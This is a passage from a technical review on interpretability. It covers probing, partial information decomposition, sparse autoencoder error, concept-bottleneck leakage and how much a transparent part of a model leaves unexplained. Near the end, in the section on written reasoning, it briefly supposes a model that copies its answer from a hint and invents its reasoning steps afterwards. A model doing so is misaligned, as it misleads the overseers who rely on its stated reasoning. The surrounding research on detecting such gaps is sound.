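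Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple classes, such as linear predictors with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. This guarantee covers only information the class can extract, so it doesn't conflict with the limits on certifying mutual information from a sample.

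### Conditional probing

Researchers used to compare activations with a baseline by training a probe on each and subtracting the scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this method can miss information that the activations add to the baseline. If activations identified a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word alone leaves it open, a probe on them would do much worse than a probe on the word. The difference would be negative, even though the activations provide exactly the information the word lacks.

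Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline and the activations together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The gain is the first probe's score minus the second's. With the logarithmic penalty as the score, it estimates

I_V(O→Y|T) = H_V(Y|T) − H_V(Y|O,T).

Conditional probing measures the usable version of conditional mutual information, so it corresponds to Uni(O) + Syn, the gain from adding O to T. The older method corresponds to Uni(O) − Uni(T), the gain from replacing T with O. In the running example with independent errors, the older method would give 0.253 bits and conditional probing 0.358 bits. But a linear probe captures only some of the synergy. It can use one signal to cancel noise in the other, but it can't detect an exclusive-or between them.

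Hewitt and colleagues tested linear probes on ELMo, an older language model. Their baseline was ELMo's first step, which represents each word by itself. Two further layers take the context into account. The table shows the gain over the baseline in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
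| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The second layer seems to have lost 0.04 bits of information about parts of speech when measured by subtraction. The measured loss is half as large with conditional probing, so about half of it was information that the word alone already provides. The effect was similar in RoBERTa, a later model with twelve such layers. Information about parts of speech that the word alone doesn't provide lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction suggested.

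The true conditional gain can't be smaller than the difference between the two separate scores, because a probe that sees both signals can ignore the baseline. For sentiment, the measured gain is 0.17 bits, while subtraction gives 0.18. This discrepancy must come from rounding or imperfect training, so differences of 0.01 bits in this table mean little.

### How large should the probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most powerful probe available, because any probe's score gives a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Others prefer simple probes, because a powerful one may compute the property itself. In the exclusive-or example, the network's measured contribution disappears when the probe has a hidden layer. Similarly, a linear probe got more information about parts of speech from ELMo's second layer than from the words alone, but a probe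 with one hidden layer did not.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has only memorised a label for each word. They gave each word a random label and tested whether the probe could learn those labels too. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the random one is less likely to have relied on memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues object that this penalises remembering words, which is a large part of knowing a language.

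The two sides are answering different questions. A powerful probe is better for finding out whether information survives in the activations at all, and a simple one for finding out whether the network has put that information into a convenient form. A more convenient form is the only thing the network can add to its full input. Since the gain can rise or fall as the class of predictors grows, a reported gain means little unless researchers also state the class they used. The gain is most convincing when they report it for several sizes of probe.

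Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, penalises a probe for its complexity. It counts the bits needed to send both the probe and the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them positive, which would take 1,000 bits to send directly. A simple probe that takes 300 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty per label reduces the total to 500 bits. A more accurate probe that takes 700 bits to describe and leaves 0.1 bits per label gives a total of 800. A probe that memorises every label leaves no uncertainty, but describing it takes about 1,000 bits, about the same as sending the labels directly.

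This makes the result less sensitive to the exact design of the probe. But as Hewitt and colleagues note, the analyst still has to choose a class of probes and a way of describing them. The measure also gives a better score when a probe needs fewer examples to learn the property, which usable information does not take into account.

### Is the information already in the text?

For a language model, the simplest strong reference is a classifier that reads the input text. Recent studies often use one that counts words and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for sentiment with a readout from activations, compared with 0.83 for the word-count classifier. Much of the gap comes from phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. Toxic language is easier to recognise from single words, and the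 word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.904 on that task.

That last figure depends on how much training data the reference gets. With 500 labelled texts instead of about 5,000, the word counts reached only 0.836 for toxicity. A study that trained its reference on the smaller set would overstate what the activations add by almost 0.07. *Structured but Silent* (2026) avoids this problem by training its baselines on the same 1,600 queries as its probes. One of those baselines uses sentence embeddings from another neural network, so it is stronger than word counts but not transparent.

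The advantage of activations over text also varies within a single study. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses probes to identify the kind of step a language model is taking as it reasons. The probes beat the best text classifier overall in all three models, but the text classifier was slightly better at identifying when a model was breaking a problem into parts, a step that models introduce with standard phrases.

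Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting every probe score relative to two others. The floor is the best score possible from a set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best possible from everything the network received. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small networks trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies from study to study. The probe was trained to predict the studies' total precision, and the floor was how well their reported sampling errors alone could predict it. Garg then changed the data so that sampling error mattered more. The table gives explained variance (R²) for the largest network.

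| Score | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell sharply, and so did the gain from conditional probing, from 0.58 to 0.31. The data had become less informative, but the activations kept about the same share of the information left to find. An analyst could easily misread the drops as a sign that the activations had become less informative.

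For real models, nobody knows the exact ceiling. Underestimating it makes the share look too high, so the method is safest when researchers have tried hard to predict the target from the full input. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models' activations represent: geography, the state of an Othello board, whether a statement is true, and the user's demographics. Some of the claims held up against a floor calculated from the text, but the text largely explained others.

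### When the reference is another signal from a model

Many studies compare a probe with the model's answer instead of with the input. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looks for environmental, social and governance topics in text. In all twelve comparisons, a linear probe did better than the model's answer.

The probe has an advantage in such comparisons, because it learns from labelled examples. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) makes this easy to see. When a language model reads a patient's notes and gives a yes-or-no prediction, the margin between the two answers is approximately

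margin ≈ u · h,

where h is the list of final activations and u is a fixed list of weights, one for each activation. A linear probe on the same activations simply replaces u with weights fitted to recorded outcomes. If the probe does better, the activations contain information that the answer leaves out. But the recorded outcomes, which the model didn't have when it answered, were needed to find the right weights. The same applies to *Inside-Out*, whose internal scores come from a classifier trained on which answers were correct.

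Combining two signals tests more directly whether they carry different information. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) pairs probes with language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task. Many pairs did better than either member alone, which suggests that each had information the other lacked. One pair did much worse than its probe alone. That result reflects a poor way of combining the signals, because an ideal combination could never do worse than either one.

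The reference can also be another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model has private information about whether its own answers are right. A probe might predict correctness from the question alone, since some topics are harder than others, so the study also trains probes on the activations of different models reading the same questions. Only information that the model's own activations add beyond those of the other models can count as private. This test is demanding, but it measures what one opaque model knows beyond another, and people may be unable to understand either.

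### PID between neurons

Researchers have also applied PID inside networks, with neurons as the sources. *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) defines representational complexity as the average number of neurons a person would have to observe at once to get a piece of information about the target. It is 1 if each piece of information is available from a single neuron, and equals the number of neurons if the information appears only when all of them are combined. When four neurons each signal one of four categories, the complexity is 1. For an exclusive-or of two neurons with eight levels each, it is 1.89, slightly below 2 because the paper uses shared exclusions to define redundancy.

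Small networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each activation could take only eight values, which kept the information finite and meaningful. In 20 training runs, complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers, so the networks gradually made information about the digit available from fewer neurons.

Full PID doesn't extend to large networks, because it has 7,579 parts with five neurons and more than 7.8 million with six. Analysing a few neurons at a time isn't a good substitute. Information that seems to require two neurons may also be available from a third that the analyst left out, and information that requires six neurons won't appear.

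These objections apply to *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), which averages over pairs of neurons in six image-recognition networks. Networks with a larger share of redundancy had steadier accuracy when the researchers added blur, noise or fog to the images, and the rankings by redundancy and steadiness matched perfectly on both sets of images. The match is striking, but there were only six networks, and they differ in many other ways. The study also uses minimum mutual information, which rules out unique information for the weaker neuron in each pair.

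### Two studies of vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so image and text are natural sources for a PID. Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about how these models combine image and text.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models had more synergy on the two sets that test general visual reasoning and whether the model reports objects that aren't in the image (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74). The correlation was weaker on a medical set and a set about relations between objects (0.43 and 0.36), where models depended more on the text.

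*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) analysed every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. At the final layer, about 82% of the information was unique to language, and synergy was small. Xiu and colleagues also studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, but found that synergy was the largest part of the information by the end of training. The two studies differed in the questions they used, and even more in their methods.

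| | Xiu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Image and text as they enter the model | Activations at the image and question positions in each layer |
| Target | The model's own answer | The correct answer, or the model's score for it |
| Definition | BROJA | Minimum mutual information |
| Estimator | The neural estimator of Liang and colleagues | Normalizing flows and a Gaussian formula |

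The choice of sources could explain much of the disagreement. As a model processes its input, the question positions draw information from the image positions, so by the final layer, information "unique to language" can include a great deal that came from the image. Wu and colleagues interpret their result as a translation of visual evidence into the language part of the model. Xiu and colleagues instead measured the sources before any mixing, so an answer that needs both the image and the question counts as synergy. The same computation can therefore be classed as synergy when measured at the input and as unique information when measured at the final layer.

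The numbers from Wu and colleagues also have problems. The paper's summary reports synergy below 2%, but its results for LLaVA-1.5-7B give 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%. Under the stated definition, one of the two unique parts should be zero, yet both are positive in five of the six tasks. The total of 22 bits is also implausibly high. Even if all 900 questions had different correct answers, the entropy of the answers would be only 9.8 bits. If the target is instead a single score, the Gaussian formula gives 22 bits only if the activations leave less than a trillionth of the score's variance unexplained.

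Wu and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute values and emphasise the pattern across layers, which was almost the same in both models. But they used the same estimator on both, so an error in the method could also produce this similarity.

Xiu and colleagues' estimates are more plausible, since none exceeds the 2 bits possible with four answer choices. But the estimates depend on replacing the image with random noise to find out what a model would answer from the text alone, and a model might react differently to noise than to a missing image.

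### Information that is present and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that this doesn't show the model uses that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise treats carrying information and being able to use it as separate requirements for a representation.

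The formula for the yes-or-no margin shows how a probe could predict deaths accurately from information that has no effect on the model's answer. Suppose the probe reads the risk of death from the final activations with weights w. Moving the activations a distance a in the direction of w changes the margin by a(u · w). If u · w = 0, the answer stays the same however far they move. This test isn't enough for an earlier layer, because later layers could still turn the information into something that affects the answer.

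Garg's networks show a milder form of the same gap between holding information and using it well. Before the data changed, the networks' errors were within 3% of the ideal for someone who knew how much the true effects varied. After the change, the activations still held about the same share of the available information, but the errors rose to more than twice that ideal.

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers can erase that information and check whether the answer changes, or replace some activations with those from a different input and check whether the answer changes to match that input. Xiu and colleagues instead removed the whole image. On the two sets of questions where synergy correlated with accuracy, models with more synergy lost more accuracy (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). This supports the view that synergy reflects real dependence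 on the image, but it doesn't identify which activations matter.

Wu and colleagues blocked the question positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B from drawing on the image positions. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and total information would all rise, but all three rose in only two of the six tasks. In a task about spatial relations, for example, vision-unique information rose by 18% and synergy by 26%. In three other tasks, total information fell slightly. Blocking the path changed the decomposition, but the decomposition only describes activations. The experiment would be better evidence that the model uses this information if it had also measured how the answers changed.

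Interventions can also reveal information that probes miss. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes an experiment by Nadaf with "function vectors", which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though three decoders, including a two-layer probe, had failed to read the answer from the activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

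A probe can extract information that the network doesn't use, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants better predictions can use whatever a probe extracts, even if the network's own risk score doesn't depend on it. An auditor who wants to know why the network gave a patient a high score needs evidence that the network used the information, because even an accurate probe can point to the wrong explanation.

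## How much knowledge is left outside the interpreted part of a model?

Interpretability methods usually explain only part of a network. The explained part can serve as the transparent reference T, and the rest of the network is the remainder R, so both sources are inside the same system. An auditor who wants to rely on the explanation needs to know how much information about the outcome R adds to T.

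Two designs make this split explicit. A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts (T), such as "black wings", and then predicts the outcome Y, such as a bird's species, from those scores. Some versions add a side channel (R), a set of unnamed numbers that the last step can also use.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary, plus an error. Researchers hope that people can understand the features, so the sum, called the reconstruction, is T and the error is R. The analyst has to choose the outcome Y, because an autoencoder doesn't come with one. Y could be the next word of the text, the model's own answer, or a fact such as whether a patient died.

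In both designs, the remainder contributes I(Y;R|T), the information about Y gained by adding R to T. This gain includes R's unique information and its synergy with T. The auditor should count both, because neither is available from T alone.

### Why explained variance is the wrong measure

The usual score for an autoencoder is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Suppose the activations are two independent numbers, A and B, each equally likely to be positive or negative, with variances of 9 and 1, and the decision Y is the sign of B. An interpretation that captures only A explains 90% of the variance but gives no information about Y. If the network stored B on a scale ten times larger, the same interpretation would explain only 8% of the variance, even though A and B would carry the same information.

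In every row of the next table, the interpretation captures A and explains 90% of the variance. The other columns are in bits, and the values in the last column hold for any definition without negative parts.

| What Y is | A alone | B alone | Added by B | Unique to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether A and B have the same sign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign of A, where B is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
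| Sign of A, where B is always A/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A probe on the remainder alone would mislead in two of these cases. When Y depends on whether the signs match, it finds nothing, even though predicting Y requires B. When B is a scaled copy of A, it finds a full bit that the interpretation already provides. Unique information is correctly zero for the copy, but it is also zero when Y depends on matching signs. Comparing a probe on both parts with a probe on the interpreted part alone gives the right answer in every case if the probes are flexible enough.

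Real language models can be even more lopsided than this example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. It comes from a few unusually large values that can be nearly the same whatever the text. If w is that direction's share of the variance, and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

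unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share elsewhere.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. That error is about 890 times as large as the overall score suggests.

The 33% is still a share of variance, not of information. But the error outside the main direction did affect behaviour. Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. In the models where this direction dominated, the new reconstructions did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions with the same number of active features.

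Other comparisons also find that explained variance is a poor guide. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at one place in a small Gemma model. Unexplained variance had almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of how badly the features predicted the model's behaviour. In *ReSAE* (2026), autoencoders with lower explained variance had more useful features, as the score of probes that read only one feature rose from 0.786 to 0.840.

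An autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data with 3,200 known features. One common type of autoencoder reconstructed the data well but recovered only three of the features, while another type recovered 99.9%. Calling a reconstruction "the interpreted part" therefore assumes that someone has checked what its features mean.

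### What autoencoders leave out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error of public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear equation to predict the error from the original activations. It typically explained about half of the variance in the error, with a range of 15% to 72%. The size of the error was even easier to predict.

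The linearly predictable half of the remainder shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it probably includes features that a larger autoencoder would learn. In the middle layers, the nonlinear half stayed about constant across dictionaries whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features was fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each half, the one for the nonlinear half reconstructed its input less well and learned features that were harder to interpret. Larger dictionaries alone may therefore never remove all of the remainder.

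Training autoencoders on a narrower domain helps to some extent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones did, but the remaining error was more purely nonlinear. The uninterpreted part of a hospital's model could therefore be smaller than a general benchmark suggests, but also harder to explain.

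Researchers can measure what the error reveals about an outcome by replacing the model's original activations with the reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts the next word. The measures above don't test this. Engels and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 2 9B, then added back each of the two parts of the error separately. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so variance was a reasonable guide to the average loss in this model. Gemma 2 9B is also the model least dominated by a single direction in Delisle and Tan's study. An average over ordinary text can still hide a part of the error that matters only for a rare decision.

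The extra loss also doesn't exactly measure the information in the remainder, because the later layers were trained on the original activations, not the reconstruction. The Gemma reconstructions, for example, are about 10% too small. Shrinking every activation by the same factor destroys no information, but it can still make the later layers predict worse. Retraining those layers on the reconstruction would separate the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by an unfamiliar format.

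Averaging the change in loss can also mislead, because improvements in some predictions can offset harm to others. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) avoid this in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* by averaging the absolute change in loss for each piece of text. They use this average, along with the reconstruction, to calculate an upper limit on the original model's loss. They call the limit informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all possible words. Their autoencoders for three language models passed, but the standard is low enough that a reconstruction could pass and still omit most of what the model knows about a particular disease.

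Probes can test a specific outcome. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They imagined an analyst who chooses among five kinds of probe on the full activations, then added probes on an autoencoder's features to the options. The analyst picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new cases fell slightly. Feature probes also didn't help on average when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

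So the readable features gave no general advantage over the full activations, even in conditions where simpler inputs might have helped. But the study doesn't isolate the autoencoder's error, because each feature probe used at most 128 features, and some of what a probe missed may have been in the thousands of others. Conditional probing of the error, with all the features as the baseline, would be a direct test.

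Such a test has to specify a class of predictors, like linear probes, because a predictor with unlimited computing power could often work out the text from the reconstruction alone. The reconstruction error would then add almost no information.

### Named concepts and a side channel

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training, and their list is usually incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses the gap as I(Y;X|C), where X is the input, Y is the label, and C is the true values of the chosen concepts. If it is above zero, the input contains information about the label that a model restricted to those concepts can't use.

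The paper demonstrates this with photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 named concepts. A model restricted to the concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Adding a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers raised this to 73.3%, while the concept scores stayed almost as accurate. At least part of the 26-point gain must come from outside the named concepts, because after users corrected several concepts, the model with the side channel was more accurate than the restricted model was with all 22 correct. Some of the gain could also come from the side channel correcting errors in the concept scores.

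Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a side channel can be harmless if it supplies only what the concepts lack and correcting a wrong concept still improves the prediction. Training encourages this if it includes examples in which every concept has its true value. For a given species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same as in the restricted model, which is about the same overlap as between two restricted models.

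This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but not that the remainder is small. The 500 unnamed numbers raised accuracy by 26 points even though few of them were among the five largest weights. Many small weights can have a large combined effect, so an auditor who reads only the largest ones would miss that effect.

### Leakage through the concept scores

The remainder can also be hidden inside the concept scores. Suppose a model distinguishes two equally common species, and wing colour is unrelated to species. When the wings are black, the model scores "black wings" as 0.9 for the first species and 0.8 for the second. When they aren't, it scores 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Each score occurs for only one species, so the exact score is always enough to identify the species. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes all information about species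 but still gives the right wing colour every time.

Now add a side channel that also identifies the species. It adds 1 bit to the rounded score and nothing to the unrounded one. An analyst who uses the unrounded scores as T will conclude that the model has no knowledge outside its named concepts, although all of its knowledge about species is outside them. The chain rule shows where the missing bit went. If C is the true concept and Ĉ the model's score, then

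I(Y;Ĉ,R|C) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) + I(Y;R|Ĉ,C).

The left side is all the information the model has beyond the true concept. The first term on the right is leakage, and the second is what the side channel still adds.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this with artificial data in which the concepts reveal nothing about the outcome. Models with unrounded scores still predicted the outcome accurately, but accuracy fell to nearly 50% when the scores were rounded. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) provides two terms that help explain why. A score is sufficient if it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Ordinary training rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise extra information.

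Concept accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on extra information carried in its concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared three pairs of models. The two models in each pair were almost equally accurate at predicting both the concepts and the outcome. When every concept score was replaced with its true value, one model in each pair matched the best its final step could do. The other fell short by 14, 30 or 67 percentage points, because it had relied on information that the corrections erased.

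Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its score for tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope, might also contain hidden information about signs that the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses.

Leakage can be measured in bits in two ways, by adding the score to the true concept or by replacing the concept with the score. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information about the outcome Y that the score Ĉ adds to the true concept C. Parisini and colleagues use I(Y;Ĉ) − I(Y;C), divided by the entropy of Y and set to zero if negative. This difference equals the score's unique information minus the concept's, Uni(Ĉ) − Uni(C), so when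 a score loses some information about its concept, the loss can cancel an equal amount of leakage. Suppose the outcome is two fair bits, the concept is the first, and a badly trained score tracks the second. The difference is zero, even though the score adds one bit of information about the outcome to what the concept provides.

The difference still helps detect models that lose accuracy when their concepts are corrected. Across eight datasets, its correlation with this loss after correcting every concept ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. The measure mostly fell when it should have, but the estimates depended on the classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the true value.

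Rounding reduces leakage but may not remove it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures what a model's unrounded scores add to its rounded ones, so a model that uses only rounded scores has zero leakage by definition. But rounded scores can still leak information beyond the true concepts through their errors. For example, if a model wrongly predicts black wings mainly for one species, the error is a clue to the species. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) also warns that leakage may occur whatever form the concept scores take. An audit should therefore use the true concepts as T where people have recorded them.

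### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Researchers can also divide a model's weights into an interpreted part and a remainder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits 24 weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces. About 10,000 pieces were in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. A further component holds whatever the pieces do not reproduce.

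The weights are the same for every input, so they alone have no mutual information with any outcome. For the information terms to apply, T must be the prediction the model makes with only the interpreted pieces. The next table shows how well such reduced models predicted the next word fragment. The third column converts the increase in loss to bits, and the last shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

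| What the model keeps | Loss | Bits lost per fragment | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | about 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Every piece with any estimated importance for the input | 2.94 | 0.33 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.45 | 8.0% |

Together, the pieces reproduce nearly all of the model's performance. But someone explaining a single prediction will look only at the few hundred pieces that seem to matter for it, and those leave out much more. What they leave out is the relevant remainder for an auditor, even though the method has identified every piece in it.

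How much knowledge seems to be left out also depends on the scale. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible fragments would give a loss of about 10.8. The model with a loss of 2.94 keeps 97% of the original's improvement over guessing, but it performs no better than the original did 12% of the way through training. The last improvements are the hardest to learn, so a model can keep nearly 100% of the improvement in loss and still lack most of what training achieved.

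Removing the whole remainder at once can also make it look unimportant. Two pieces may push the output in opposite directions, so removing both changes nothing, even though removing either one alone changes a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore searched for the most damaging way to remove, fully or partly, the pieces that their method had labeled unimportant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack, but the "unimportant" pieces have effects that ordinary tests don't reveal.

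### Written reasoning as the readable part

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read, so it is a natural choice for T, with the activations as O. Halder and colleagues applied PID to such text, but both of their sources are parts of the text. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer.

If a model has to calculate 3x + 2y, a step that gives 3x and a step that gives 2y are synergistic, because the answer requires both. A later step that repeats an earlier calculation is redundant. Halder and colleagues call a step repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier text is more than a constant, such as 1.25, times the larger of its unique information and its synergy.

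One problem contains only one piece of reasoning, which isn't enough to estimate probabilities, so the researchers had another language model write up to 50 versions of each problem with different numbers. They converted each step and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorted the lists into ten clusters, and calculated the BROJA measure from the counts. On human-labelled reasoning steps, the method identified repetition with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for a simple measure of text similarity.

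Fifty versions are very few for ten clusters per variable. Lorenz and colleagues' rule of thumb would require more than 4,000, even with bias correction. The method's strong correlations with reasoning length (0.73 to 0.95 on a set of school mathematics problems) are less impressive than they seem, because the score for a whole piece of reasoning is its number of repetitive steps, and longer reasoning has more steps that could be repetitive.

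Better estimates still wouldn't measure information that exists only in the activations, because the four parts add up to the information in the text. If two models wrote exactly the same reasoning, but one had copied its answer from a hint and invented the steps afterwards, the decomposition would be identical for both.

The final answer is also the wrong target for finding omissions in a complete text. The text usually states the answer, so the activations can't add any information about it, and I(Y;O|T) is zero however much the model left out. An analyst could choose another target, such as whether the model used the hint, or cut the text off before it reveals the answer. Conditional probing could then measure how much the activations add to what a reader can predict from the text.

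## What have comparisons of complex models with simpler ones found?

Researchers also compare whole models. Engineers do this to compress a large network into a small one, social scientists to look for new hypotheses in a network's predictions, and economists to measure how much a theory leaves unexplained. Each group has its own definition of what the complex model captures beyond the simple one.

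### What a teacher network has left to teach

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. Dissanayake and colleagues use the teacher's unique information under BROJA to measure what the student has left to learn, and count redundant information as knowledge already transferred. The teacher's total information is fixed because the teacher doesn't change while the student trains, so its unique information falls by the same amount as the redundant information rises.

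Many earlier methods instead maximise the mutual information between the teacher's activations and the student's, regardless of the task. Dissanayake and colleagues prove that this can favour copying information irrelevant to the task. Suppose the teacher's signal has two independent parts, Z, which contains all its information about the task, and G, which contains none. The student can copy only one of them. If G has more entropy than Z, the student maximises mutual information by copying G, and so gains no information about the task. Copying Z always maximises redundant information about the task.

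For example, suppose the task is to predict a bit that is 1 in 20% of cases, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The teacher's signal contains that bit and an unrelated coin toss, which has an entropy of 1 bit. A student with a single yes-or-no output matches the teacher best by reporting the coin toss. In practice, students also train on the correct labels, which pull them toward Z, so the theorem describes a conflict between two goals rather than an inevitable failure.

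Calculating BROJA redundancy is too slow to repeat throughout training. Dissanayake and colleagues prove that a different definition of redundancy, by Griffith and Ho, never exceeds the BROJA value, and they train the student to raise this lower bound. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Freeze the student. Train a small filter on the teacher's activations to predict the label, while keeping its output close to that of a similar filter on the student's activations.
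2. Freeze the teacher's filter. Train the student and its filter to match that filter's output, alongside ordinary training on the labels.

The method raises the bound only if the remaining mismatch between the two filters gives no information about the label once the student's filter output is known. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test how closely this condition holds.

They compared their method with one that maximises mutual information, using trained teachers and untrained ones with random weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two methods did equally well with a trained teacher, but the mutual-information method lost much more accuracy with an untrained one. The table shows the students' accuracy on two harder sets: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and photographs of 200 bird species.

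| How the student learned | CIFAR-100, trained teacher | CIFAR-100, untrained teacher | Birds, trained teacher | Birds, untrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy method | 50% | 41% | 65% | 33% |
| Mutual-information method | 67% | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| Labels only, no teacher | 43% | 43% | 36% | 36% |

The redundancy method protects a student from a useless teacher, as the theorem suggests, but it isn't the best choice in any column. With a trained teacher, the mutual-information method did better by 17 points on CIFAR-100 and 5 points on birds. With an untrained teacher, the redundancy method did slightly worse than using no teacher. It therefore has an advantage only when engineers don't know whether their teacher is good. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had learned from 500 images per class and the students from only 100, so copying the teacher's activations in full may have helped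 the students in ways that a measure of task information doesn't capture.

Dissanayake and colleagues also estimated the decomposition. With a trained teacher, unique information in the teacher fell and redundancy rose as the student trained, while both stayed near zero with an untrained teacher. The definitions predict these directions, but the amounts are unreliable. For CIFAR-100, they sorted each network's activations into just three clusters, which can carry at most 1.58 of the 6.64 bits needed to identify one of 100 equally common classes. The calculation wasn't feasible for the bird images.

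A student model can be smaller than its teacher and still be opaque. The student for the bird photographs has 18 layers and its teacher has 34, and people can't follow the workings of either. The teacher's unique information measures what the student has yet to learn from it. This would measure knowledge beyond a transparent model's only if the student were a transparent model, such as a short decision tree.

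### Turning a network's signal into named features

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used a readable reference model and extended it with help from the opaque model. They studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. The opaque model, a neural network, predicted these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone.

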